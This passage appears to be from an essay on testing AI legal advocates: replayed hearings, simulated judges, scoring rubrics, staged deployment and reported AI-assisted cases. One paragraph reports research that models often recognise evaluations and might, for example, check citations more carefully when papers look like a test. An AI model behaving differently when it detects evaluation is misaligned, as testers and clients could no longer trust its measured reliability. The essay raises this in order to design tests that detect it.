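Unikowsky discloses that he left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers and tidied the transcript a little. Some editing of this kind is unavoidable in a simple replay because the justices were responding to a human.

Suppose Reyes's lawyer tells the judge that Cole could have emailed the list at any time. The judge asks, "Did she ever tell him that she still used that address?" That follow-up could decide the case. In a replay, the AI system might answer the first question by discussing only the wording of section 12. The follow-up would then seem out of place, and a tester who dropped it would remove one of the hardest questions of the hearing. The system's own answer might invite a different attack, but a replay has no judge to make it.

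A more careful replay would go like this:

1. Choose a hearing that took place after the model's training ended.
2. Before running the model, sort the questions into those that stand alone and those that depend on an earlier answer. Write down any exclusions and the reasons for them.
3. Give the system the papers that the advocate had, and set a word limit for each answer.
4. Ask the stand-alone questions directly. For each follow-up, supply the real transcript up to that point, including the human's answers, and ask the system to continue.
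5. Remove stumbles and false starts from the human's answers, put both sets in the same format, and have lawyers who don't know the case's advocates compare them blind. Other people should check every answer against the record.

The fourth step lets the tester keep the follow-up questions, but the system then has to defend the positions the human took, including any foolish concessions. The tester should report results for follow-up and stand-alone questions separately, because only the answers to stand-alone questions show what the system would have said on its own.

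### The TikTok replication

Ho and Martin repeated the experiment using newer models and the case *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, a challenge to the US law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. For one question, the government's lawyer had to distinguish the case from *Lamont*, a precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. In its first answer, the model made arguments that the real lawyer, Daniel Tenny, developed only after Judge Sri Srinivasan pressed him.

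This result is more informative than a general impression of fluency because it shows where the human fell behind. It may still overstate the model's ability, because the appeal court and the Supreme Court had both ruled on the TikTok law by January 2025 and a newer model could have trained on their opinions. Ho and Martin also describe selected answers and give no score for the whole hearing, so it is unclear how often the model did better than Tenny and how often it did worse.

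In the same replication, the model accepted the fabricated holding mentioned earlier. The question misstated *Holder*, a key case on how far courts should defer to Congress and the executive on threats to national security. A government lawyer who relies on a false reading of that case could damage the client's position on the central issue.

Replaying only real questions will seldom reveal this weakness because judges usually describe leading cases correctly, so the tester has to add false premises. Above the Law points out that a judge could do the same to trap an AI advocate.

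### A model on the bench

An interactive test avoids mismatched follow-ups by having a language model play the judge. The model reads the court papers, asks a question, and chooses its next one after seeing the answer. It can question a person preparing for court or an AI advocate under test, and it can do so hundreds of times.

Ho and Martin had a model generate questions that a D.C. Circuit panel might ask. When they showed one real question and one generated question to people at a judicial conference, the audience was divided over which a human had asked. But the model's questions covered the issues in about the same proportion as the briefs did, while judges often use a hearing to probe what the parties avoided. The model's questions also did not build on one another, though judges' questions often do.

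The most detailed study of simulated judges is *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026). (They are a different group from Zhang, Gray and colleagues, who tested arguments from precedent.) The researchers used transcripts from 62 US Supreme Court cases. At a chosen point in a hearing, they gave a model the facts, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and asked it to write that justice's remark. They built eight simulators from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the eight were agents that could search the case files and look up the justices' voting records.

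The evaluation of the simulators uses 20 metrics because a hearing has no single correct next question. The metrics cover realism, legal issues, variety, tone, and whether the simulated justice detects that something has gone wrong.

To rate realism, law students and graduate researchers compared two possible remarks and picked the more realistic one, declared a tie or marked both as bad. The best simulator, the Gemini agent, had a win rate of 55.6 percent, with ties counting as half a win. The justices' real remarks came fifth out of nine, with 41.1 percent. That was close to the average, which was only about 42 percent because a pair marked "both bad" counted against both. Zhang and colleagues caution against concluding that models outperform justices. Real justices sometimes make neutral or procedural remarks, while the researchers had told the models to probe the argument. Judging by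 the counts, the annotators also worked from only 19 points in the hearings. The ratings do show that the annotators found the simulated questions believable, but that is a low standard for a bench that is supposed to test an advocate.

To test whether the simulators raised the same legal issues as the justices, the researchers took 30 sections of argument, each starting with an advocate's opening statement, and had GPT-4o list the issues that the justices went on to raise. Each simulator then produced questions in response to the opening statement, three times for each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the issues, but when a question had to address every part of an issue, the best simulator covered 41 percent.

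The difference between the two figures can determine whether practice is useful. In a tax case, one issue was whether decisions by an appeals office of the US tax authority are formal and binding or merely informal. A simulated justice asked why part of such a decision could not go to the Tax Court. That counted as touching on the issue, but an advocate who prepared only for that question might not have been ready to explain what makes a decision formal. The measure also counts only the issues that the simulator found, not the questions that no justice would have asked, and 27 attempts could include many of those.

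The simulators asked fewer kinds of question than real justices do. In *Facts & Fictions*, a blog post about the study, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues say that the simulators almost never asked hypotheticals. A good hypothetical changes one fact at a time to find where the advocate's rule stops working, and the researchers think current models struggle with this. In Reyes's case, simulators that don't ask hypotheticals might never ask what would happen if her email account had been full.

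### When the bench doesn't object

The simulators did worst in tests where the advocate misbehaved. GPT-4o wrote 50 remarks that broke courtroom decorum, 50 that provoked a justice by expressing opposing political views, and 50 that conceded a significant part of the advocate's case. Another model judged whether the simulated justice objected. Even the best simulators objected to less than 40 percent of the breaches of decorum and less than 10 percent of the remarks in each of the other two groups.

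In one example, the advocate answered a question about a rule from 1946 by suggesting that everyone start wearing fedoras and smoking cigars in court. A simulated judge based on Llama 3.3 said that it was not amused and repeated the question. One based on GPT-4o politely moved on to the wording of the rule.

The marking may have been too strict in places. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated justice was marked as failing to object when a government lawyer changed position. The justice had described the government's position as it was "until a moment ago" and asked whether the government still held it. Many lawyers would call that a pointed objection. A human check of all the responses to switched sides could raise the figure, though it would have to rise a long way before the simulated bench was reliable.

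Simulated judges that ask hostile questions may still fail to challenge a serious mistake. The simulators asked more adversarial questions than the real justices did, and the best of them caught over 80 percent of the logical errors in seven of ten categories. They did this partly because one set of instructions told them to pick at even minor flaws. Yet the same models let an advocate abandon the client's case, a failure that a tester would have missed by judging the bench on its tone.

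If a simulated bench doesn't challenge mistakes, passing its hearing doesn't show that an AI advocate is sound, because a bad advocate would pass too. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that an advocate is sound or that it will make one fatal concession in every hearing, such as accepting that Reyes's 30 days ran from 20 June. The tester counts any hearing without an objection as a pass. If the bench objects to one fatal concession in ten, the bad advocate passes 90 percent of the time. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the advocate is bad only from 50 to 47 percent. Ten passes in a row would lower it to 26 percent if the bench's failures were independent, but a model that tends to agree will probably fail in the same way each time. If the bench objected to nine fatal concessions in ten, a single pass would lower the chance to 9 percent.

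If a simulated judge misses a concession and moves on to another question, lawyers can and should find it in the transcript afterwards. But they can't learn from the transcript how the advocate would have responded if a judge had pressed the point. When the judge and the advocate are both language models, the advocate may accept the judge's false premise and the judge may accept the advocate's bad answer, and the transcript will still look like a calm and successful hearing. The simulated judge also shouldn't decide who won, because AI judges can change their decisions when the parties merely swap places.

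The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may object more often. Whichever model a tester uses, they need to test the simulated judges first. A person can play an advocate who makes 50 planned mistakes while the tester counts how many the judges challenge. None of the study's researchers or annotators had argued before an appellate court, so it would help to have experienced advocates choose the mistakes.

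Simulated judges can expose weaknesses even if their questions are easier than a real judge's, although finding none proves little. If they ask 1,000 questions overnight and the AI advocate invents a fact in three of its answers, those are three real failures for a lawyer to confirm.

### Katyal's practice partner

Neal Katyal's preparation for the US tariff case shows how tempting it is to judge a simulated bench by its best predictions. Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, argued against President Trump's tariffs in the Supreme Court in November 2025, and his side won 6–3. In a TED talk in May 2026, he described practising with an AI system from Harvey that drew on 25 years of the justices' questions and opinions. Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) reports that he displayed its predicted questions beside the real ones and called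 some "almost verbatim". One was a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett about licence fees.

The law professor Josh Blackman, who attended the hearing, remembers that exchange differently. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk* (2026), he recalls that Katyal asked Barrett to repeat her question about licences and then had to back away from an apparent concession. When Justice Neil Gorsuch asked about the Indian Commerce Clause, which covers trade with Native American tribes, Katyal said he didn't know that he had a position on it, while the government's lawyer was ready for that point. Blackman was also unimpressed that the system had predicted a question about the taxing power, because the entire case was about that power.

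The more useful criticism for a tester comes from Greil (2026), who builds a competing tool and notes that the talk didn't reveal how many questions the system had predicted or how many of them the justices asked. Katyal said the system made the licence-fee prediction a month before the hearing. By then the lower court's opinion and the government's brief had both dealt with the underlying point, so a system could have predicted the question without 25 years of transcripts.

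A proper test of predictions would seal the system's list of questions before the hearing, alongside a list by experienced lawyers, and afterwards count the listed questions that the judges asked, the listed questions they didn't ask, and the questions missing from each list. This would still measure only how well the system predicts the judges' questions, not how well an advocate answers them. The licence-fee question came up as predicted, but Blackman says Katyal still stumbled over it.

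### A script for a human bench

People are better than current simulators at following up and at noticing when an advocate has changed sides, but they ask different questions each time. To make their hearings comparable, three lawyers, at least one of them a former judge, can ask every advocate the same prepared questions and then follow up as they like. Before the hearing, lawyers who know the case should write down what counts as a good answer to each prepared question.

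The table gives examples for an advocate representing Reyes. Each answer earns up to two points.

| Type of question | Example | Two points | One point | No points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Didn't *Harper* say that the deadline binds only landlords with several flats?" | Corrects the premise from the decision and answers the judge's concern | Argues correctly but leaves the premise standing | Accepts the premise |
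| Hostile hypothetical | "Suppose her email account had been full. Would Cole still lose?" | Answers directly, with a rule that fits *Harper* and *Lane* and under which Reyes wins | Answers directly but gives no workable rule | Avoids the question, or adopts a rule that defeats Reyes |
| Request for a concession | "The 30 days began on 20 June, didn't they?" | Declines and explains why | Declines without a reason | Concedes |
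| Record question | "How much did Cole's list claim for the carpet, and where does it say so?" | Gives the right sum and page | Gives the right sum but the wrong page | Gives the wrong sum |
| Question with no known answer | "Did Cole ask the neighbours for her new address?" | Says that the record doesn't show this, and whether it matters | Admits not knowing, but then speculates | Invents an answer |
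| Repeated question | "When did the 30 days begin?", asked three times | Keeps the same position, with reasons that fit together | Keeps the position but gives conflicting reasons | Changes position without a good new reason |

Most of these need matching control questions. A system that contradicted every judge would get full marks on the questions with false premises, so the script should include an equal number of true statements in the same style, such as "Didn't *Harper* involve a landlord who could reach the tenant by email?" The advocate loses points for "correcting" those. Some requests should also invite a harmless concession. Reyes can accept for the purposes of the hearing that the carpet was stained, because a late list defeats the deduction anyway. An advocate who disputes the stain wastes time and looks evasive.

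A test that includes questions with no known answer also needs control questions that are just as obscure but can be answered from the papers. Otherwise, a system could do well by always pleading ignorance. Asked about the Indian Commerce Clause, Katyal honestly said he had no position, but the question had an answer, and his opponent had prepared one. His reply would earn no points on this scale as an answer to a legal question.

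Tests should also press false premises and requests for concessions a second time. Claude produced its Twenty-First Amendment arguments only after Unikowsky told it this was a direct order. A judge who is told that she has misread *Harper* may say, "I wrote that opinion, counsel, and I know what it held." Scorers should record the answers before and after this pressure separately, because an advocate that gives way only on the second attempt has a different weakness from one that never noticed the error, and needs a different fix.

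The judges should ask some questions three times, first early in the hearing, then from another judge in different words, and again after the bench has expressed doubt. The scorers compare the positions the system takes, because an advocate may sensibly vary its wording. If a system has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly each time and its errors are independent, it will get all three answers right about 73 percent of the time. Testers should also repeat the whole hearing in a new session, since a system can be consistent within one conversation and take the opposite position in the next.

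Answers to hypotheticals are the hardest to score because two lawyers may disagree about whether a proposed rule fits *Lane v. Pruitt*. The tester should report that disagreement as in a blind review. Answers to questions about the record can be scored by one person with the documents. Unikowsky thinks computers have a decisive advantage on record questions, and he may well be right, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how good the rest of the performance was.

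The judges shouldn't know which advocate is an AI system. A synthetic voice or a 20-second delay before every answer would reveal it. Human and AI advocates can instead send their answers in writing to the same reader, who speaks them aloud after the same short pause. This excludes delivery from the test but still lets the judges respond to what the advocate says. Other lawyers can then score the transcript, because a judge who is thinking of the next question will miss things.

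Answers need a time limit too. Katyal describes facing 50 questions in 30 minutes at the Supreme Court, or 36 seconds for each question and its answer. Claude's reply about the Twenty-First Amendment was about 200 words long, which takes around 80 seconds to say. A limit of 100 words would allow about 30 scripted questions in half an hour but leave little time for follow-ups. Making room for them would require fewer scripted questions or a longer hearing.

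The results should show the score for each type of question separately. An advocate that got full marks on 25 questions and none on five questions based on false premises would average 83 percent, but would be unsafe in front of any judge who misremembered a case. An advocate that makes any serious error fails the hearing, whatever its total score.

The tester should count serious errors by hearing, for the same reason as by brief. Even if the system made no serious errors in twenty hearings on different disputes, its true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Getting that upper limit below 2 percent takes about 150 hearings without a serious error. With three lawyers on the bench for half an hour per hearing, that is 225 hours of their combined time, not counting reading the papers or scoring transcripts. Few firms will do that for every new version of a model. A firm can use less of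 the lawyers' time by running a simulated bench first, fixing the failures it finds, and saving the human bench for the version it intends to use. The human bench will need new questions, since a developer who has seen the old ones can prepare the system for them.

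## Moving from practice to supervised real matters

A system that has done well before human judges has argued only disputes the tester chose, using papers the tester prepared. In real matters, clients bring incomplete files, opponents write back, and the developer may change the model soon after the test. Before using the system for clients, a firm has to find out which test results still hold under those conditions.

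### Results that may not carry over

Closed cases, like replayed hearings, should be newer than the model's training cut-off, the date its training text ends, so that the text doesn't include the result. A system with document search can still find the decision, so the tester also has to block anything published after the original brief. As a quick check, the tester can give the model only the parties' names and ask who won and why. If it answers correctly, the tester should drop the case.

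Closed cases also have tidy records, because lawyers spent months choosing and numbering the documents. A new client like Reyes would arrive with phone screenshots, two versions of the lease and an email with its date cut off. The tester can test the AI on the same disputes twice, once with the court file and once with the documents the client first gave the lawyer, and compare the factual errors in the resulting arguments.

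When a system is tested on a closed case, the opponent's papers respond to the human lawyer's brief, so nobody challenges the system's brief. *Khan v Aldi*, a 2026 unfair-dismissal case at Australia's Fair Work Commission, shows how badly a system's user can respond to criticism. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026) reports that a deputy president wrote to Khan twice before the hearing to say that his claim was unlikely to succeed on his own evidence. Khan's AI-generated submissions kept addressing the wrong legal question. A lawyer can test how the system handles criticism by writing a reply to its brief, and reviewers can mark the system's answer to that reply separately.

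The people who run a test usually know how to instruct a model and when to doubt it, but many real users don't. The Fair Work Commission's *Change at the Commission* (2026) reports that more people now come to the tribunal with little or no experience of workplace law, often informed by AI-generated content. The tribunal commissioned a study that surveyed 408 applicants. According to HCAMag's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*, roughly 40 percent had used generative AI on their case, and about 60 percent of those relied on a free version. The study distinguishes people who cross-check the output and ask the tool to argue against them from people who accept a fluent answer at face value. A tester should recruit participants from the group that will use the system, give them the version they would really have, and not coach them.

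Ho and Martin want courts to record the model and version behind every output, because an update may change the results. A firm should do the same and run a fixed, private set of disputes after every change to the model, its instructions or its search tool. A set of 50 disputes will reliably detect only large changes. If the rate of serious errors rose from 1 to 10 percent, the firm would almost certainly see at least one. If it rose to 3 percent, the chance would be 78 percent, but a system still at 1 percent would also produce at least one about 40 percent of the time. An error in the fixed set is therefore a reason to test further before blaming the update.

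A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might, for example, check its citations more carefully when the papers look like a moot problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to separate test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to tell the two apart. Neither publication measured the effect on legal arguments. The tester can look for one by sending half the disputes openly as a test and half through the firm's ordinary software, with realistic names and no mention of marking.

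Vendors can recognise testers and show them a different product from the one customers use. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, with phantom cars that never arrived. A firm should therefore test a legal product through an ordinary customer account.

### Steps and stopping conditions

The safest order adds one risk at a time. Testing starts with closed cases, then moves to silent running, in which the system works on clients' current papers but lawyers don't yet rely on its drafts. Lawyers then start to rely on the drafts in matters they know well enough to handle without help. The last step is to let the system do most of the work for a client who might otherwise have had no lawyer.

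| Step | Before starting | When to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | The tester has fixed the error list and the pass mark, and has chosen cases decided after the training cut-off | The system misses the pass mark or already knows the results |
| Silent running on current matters | The system has passed on closed cases, and clients have agreed to the use of their papers | Serious errors exceed the limit, or lawyers see the output before finishing their own drafts |
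| Lawyer-reviewed drafts | The system has passed on current matters, and the firm has measured how many planted errors its reviewers catch | Five of the first 100 drafts contain a serious error, or one such error reaches a court |
| Low-value claims | The reviewed drafts have passed, the client has given written consent, and a named lawyer checks every line and can correct mistakes | A serious error reaches a court, or the developer changes the model and the firm has not rerun its fixed set |

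The firm can choose a limit by calculating how likely it would be to stop at different error rates. With a limit of five serious errors in 100 drafts, it has only about a 5 percent chance of stopping by mistake if the true rate is 2 percent. If the rate is 8 percent, it has a 91 percent chance of stopping by the hundredth draft. Counting after every draft doesn't change these probabilities, because the total number of errors never goes down.

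When an error reaches a court, the firm should suspend new filings, tell the client and the court, and check its other open matters for the same mistake. It can resume once it has found and fixed the cause. A written consent form does little to protect the client unless the firm can still correct the error in time, so someone must know the deadlines for amending papers and appealing.

The planted errors matter because a lawyer may sign a document without checking it carefully. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes how Pinsent Masons, a large British law firm, misled the High Court in *Cork v Smith* after relying on search results from an AI system. Pinsent Masons then referred itself to its regulator.

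### Silent running

Medicine has an established version of silent running called a silent trial. A model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. This lets developers learn how well the model performs on current data without affecting any patient's treatment.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model had scored 0.90 in earlier testing, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, but it scored 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85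 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. The earlier test had not revealed the problem, so a hospital that skipped the silent trial would have discovered it while using the model to treat patients.

A law firm could easily have the same problem if its test files were typed documents but its clients sent photographs. Unlike doctors, who can often learn later whether a kidney was obstructed, the firm will not learn from any later event whether Reyes's brief was sound. So it has to audit the system's draft and submit it for blind review alongside the brief its lawyer filed.

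To compare the system's work with a lawyer's on a real matter, the firm gives the system the same papers on the day the lawyer starts work, then timestamps its draft and locks it away until she has finished her own brief. If she read the system's draft first, she might borrow from it, and the firm would then be partly comparing the system with itself.

Keeping the AI draft from the lawyer creates an ethical problem, because it may contain a winning point that the lawyer missed. A second lawyer, who is not working on the matter, can read the AI draft after the human brief is complete but before the filing deadline. If the second lawyer finds a serious omission in the brief, they tell the first lawyer and record having done so. The client benefits, and the reviewers still compare the two original drafts.

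The firm also has to protect its clients' documents. Slaughter and May report that the UK's immigration tribunal, in *Munir*, warned that uploading confidential documents into open AI tools should lead to a referral to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator. Ho and Martin list contract terms for courts that would also suit a law firm: the provider must not train on the material or keep it, and must restrict which staff can see the prompts.

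Time is the main practical difficulty. A firm that files 200 briefs a year needs nine months to collect 150, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. The firm has kept the papers, so it can run the new version on the same matters within days, but lawyers would still need another 300 hours to read the results.

### Garfield's small claim

Garfield, an English law firm that provides its services through AI, has publicly gone through something like these steps. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in May 2025.

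The SRA said Garfield's system would not be able to propose case law, because of the risk of hallucination, and would take a step only with the client's approval. Law Gazette reports that the regulator imposed both limits as conditions. The SRA also described compulsory insurance and closer oversight of the first claims, and said named solicitors would be responsible for everything the system produced. According to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*, Garfield says it gives no advice on the merits of a case.

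In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the firm's founder, Philip Young, says it spent two years building and testing the system. He was checking every document from live claims during a gradual launch, and planned to check only a risk-based sample once he was confident. He also said the firm could track the quality of its results mathematically, but the SRA's announcement does not include an error rate. The firm would need to check a random sample as well as the risk-based one to estimate that rate.

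Garfield's first reported court win came in June 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human-resources consultant, claimed about £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, she used Garfield to produce the letter before the claim, the claim, the response to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for trial. Robbie (2026) reports in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that this cost her around £400.

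Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li, who made the oral submissions and handled cross-examination. The AI system did not argue at the hearing. The defendant also had a solicitor and a barrister. After a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May, the judge reserved her decision, then awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

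The claim was contested, and the papers were good enough for Taquidir to win. But Li says the claim depended on whether there was an oral agreement and what its terms were. In such a dispute, a judge usually has to decide whose account to believe, so Li's questioning may have mattered more than the drafting. The win also can't show whether Garfield's system finds and uses precedents well, because the system isn't allowed to propose any.

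It is unclear whether the case tested the AI alone or the AI with a supervising lawyer. Robbie's article says that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial, while the SRA had said that supervision would be in place. The judgment is unreported, as Slaughter and May point out, so most of the details come from Garfield and its barrister. The judge made no comment on papers that openly mentioned Garfield, which Young takes as a compliment. But her silence is weak evidence of their quality, because a judge settling a £7,000 dispute has little reason to review the drafting.

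Garfield says that its users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000. Most of the disputes settled before trial, and a debtor may pay because the letter was well argued or simply because it arrived.

### Baker's employment claim

We can learn more about legal argument from Greg Baker's case, because his AI agents worked with precedents. Baker had been a casual employee at Macquarie University in Sydney, teaching the same computing subject every semester since 2023. On 12 August 2026, the Fair Work Commission ruled that he did not meet the legal definition of a casual, which entitled him to a permanent part-time post.

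The lecturer had no lawyer and, according to Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission's New Powers To Handle AI-generated Claims*, no formal legal training. ChatGPT suggested the claim while he was using it to plan his career. He gave his AI tools the emails, meeting records and case papers, and used them to draft documents, search for rulings and anticipate the university's arguments. He says in Information Age's *Macquarie IT lecturer wins Fair Work case using AI* that the agents read hundreds of rulings and found close analogies, and that he had trained them to check their own work. He paid US$200 a month for ChatGPT Pro.

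Few litigants could do what Baker did. As a computing academic, he knew how to set up AI agents and when to distrust them, and he had lived through the facts himself. In *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* (McNamara, 2026), the employment lawyer Rachel Drew says that AI can produce excellent legal results, "but only in expert hands".

Baker's claim was also narrow. The main question was whether his job lacked a "firm advance commitment to continuing and indefinite work". Commissioner Stephen Crawford considered facts such as Baker's regular teaching pattern, the students' need for a lecturer and the likelihood that the work would continue. A claim like this is much easier to argue than one with dozens of disputed events.

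The law may also have helped Baker. Lander & Rogers' *Enterprise agreement classifications cannot constrain NES rights, Fair Work Commission confirms* argues that the decision largely applied the Commission's established principle that a workplace agreement can't restrict certain statutory rights. If so, Baker had a strong case, and a good lawyer might have won it too. An appeal was still possible when the firm wrote.

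The tools still deserve some credit. Nobody had previously won a case under these provisions, and Baker says he would never have brought this one without AI. A test that gives the system a dispute and asks for a brief would not measure its ability to spot a claim, which may be more useful to a person without a lawyer than elegant drafting.

### Published wins are a selected sample

Garfield and Baker made the news because they won and because each could claim to be the first. People who use a chatbot and lose seldom call a reporter. Suppose 1,000 people bring claims with AI help and 100 of them win. If one winner in ten tells the press but only one loser in 300 does, newspapers will report 10 wins and 3 losses, which is a success rate of 77 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

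Losses usually become public when a tribunal criticises the use of AI. Mondaq's *AI Slop v Fair Work Commission* describes two losses at the tribunal that heard Baker's case. Emmanuel Tischler pasted a decision into Google's AI and filed the nine grounds of appeal it suggested, but the tribunal found none of them arguable. Sarah Byrne cited a real case as one about a health-and-safety adviser, when it was about a traffic controller. These failures are a selected sample too, because a tribunal has no reason to mention AI when a competent AI-assisted brief loses on the facts.

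A better count may soon be possible. Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required parties to disclose whether and how they used generative AI to prepare a document. If it recorded those disclosures alongside the results, it could calculate how often AI-assisted claims succeed. That figure would not show what difference AI made, because some people would not disclose their use and AI users may have weaker or stronger cases than other parties. But the Commission could audit a random sample of the disclosed documents, which would give an error rate based on a known number of documents.

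### Where to begin

Unikowsky would begin at oral argument, with his pilot in which only self-represented litigants may use AI. The AI would be prompted not to cite cases from outside the briefs. He argues partly from autonomy, since courts let people choose how to run their cases, even badly. He also says that ill-prepared lawyers are already reading AI answers from their screens at video hearings, where the judge can't tell. That point has force, because a permitted pilot would at least produce a record of the systems' answers, which Judge Rosenstengel's ban will not.

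Restricting the system to cases in the briefs gives less protection than it seems to. An instruction in a prompt doesn't prevent a model from citing something else, and a system can misdescribe a case that is in the briefs. A self-represented litigant's brief may also contain a fabricated case, which the rule would allow the system to cite aloud. The rule would not have helped in Ho and Martin's TikTok test either, because the false account of a precedent came from the question.

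Unikowsky's point that briefs matter more than oral argument is less reassuring for people without lawyers. Their briefs are often the weak part of the case, and the hearing may be their best chance to make the judge understand their argument.

The pilot has no comparison group. The court could create one by offering the same tested system to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. It could keep every question and answer, and have lawyers score both groups' answers afterwards.

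Ho and Martin propose starting with judges and court staff, who would try several leading models in a sandbox, a secure environment that the judiciary controls. The sandbox would use only public records at first. Users could put the same question to different models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research and known outcomes. Stanford runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time and contract help, and model costs of tens of thousands of dollars a month.

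Such a sandbox would expose no litigant to an untested system if judges kept it away from live cases. Judges are already using AI without a sandbox. Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work. But the sandbox would mainly test AI as a research assistant for judges, so it couldn't show what happens when a nervous tenant reads out a chatbot's answer. Unikowsky's pilot could show that, but the tenant would bear the risk. A court could reduce that risk by first having judges question an AI advocate about closed cases in the sandbox, and opening a pilot only if the system passed.

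Low-value claims are a riskier choice for a first real client than they look, because a small sum can matter a great deal to the client. The $900 that Reyes wants back might be her rent for the next month. Errors are also harder to discover and correct in small claims. The loser rarely appeals, because an appeal often costs more than the sum in dispute, and outsiders cannot find mistakes in a judgment that nobody reports.

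One reply is that the alternative is often no claim at all. Young says Taquidir could not afford lawyers and that her case would not have existed without Garfield. Even a system that sometimes fails could leave such clients better off on average. But this assumes a failed claim costs nothing. Khan had to pay A$1,230 towards Aldi's legal costs, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026). The defendant also bears part of the cost of a bad claim and never agreed to take part in a test of AI.

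Another reply is to move the risk from the client to the firm. If a serious error by the system loses Reyes's case, the firm pays her the $900 and any costs. A lawyer who didn't work on the claim can read every adverse decision before the appeal deadline, so Reyes doesn't have to find the error herself. For claims this small, compensation would cost the firm less than the supervision does.

The firm can also choose its first clients by how much losing a case would hurt them. A company with a hundred unpaid invoices can lose a £900 claim without much trouble, but a tenant who loses the same amount may be unable to pay her rent. Starting with companies protects the people with most to lose, but it gives only weak evidence about how well the system would serve tenants. Before taking them on, the firm would have to go back to silent running with tenants' papers.
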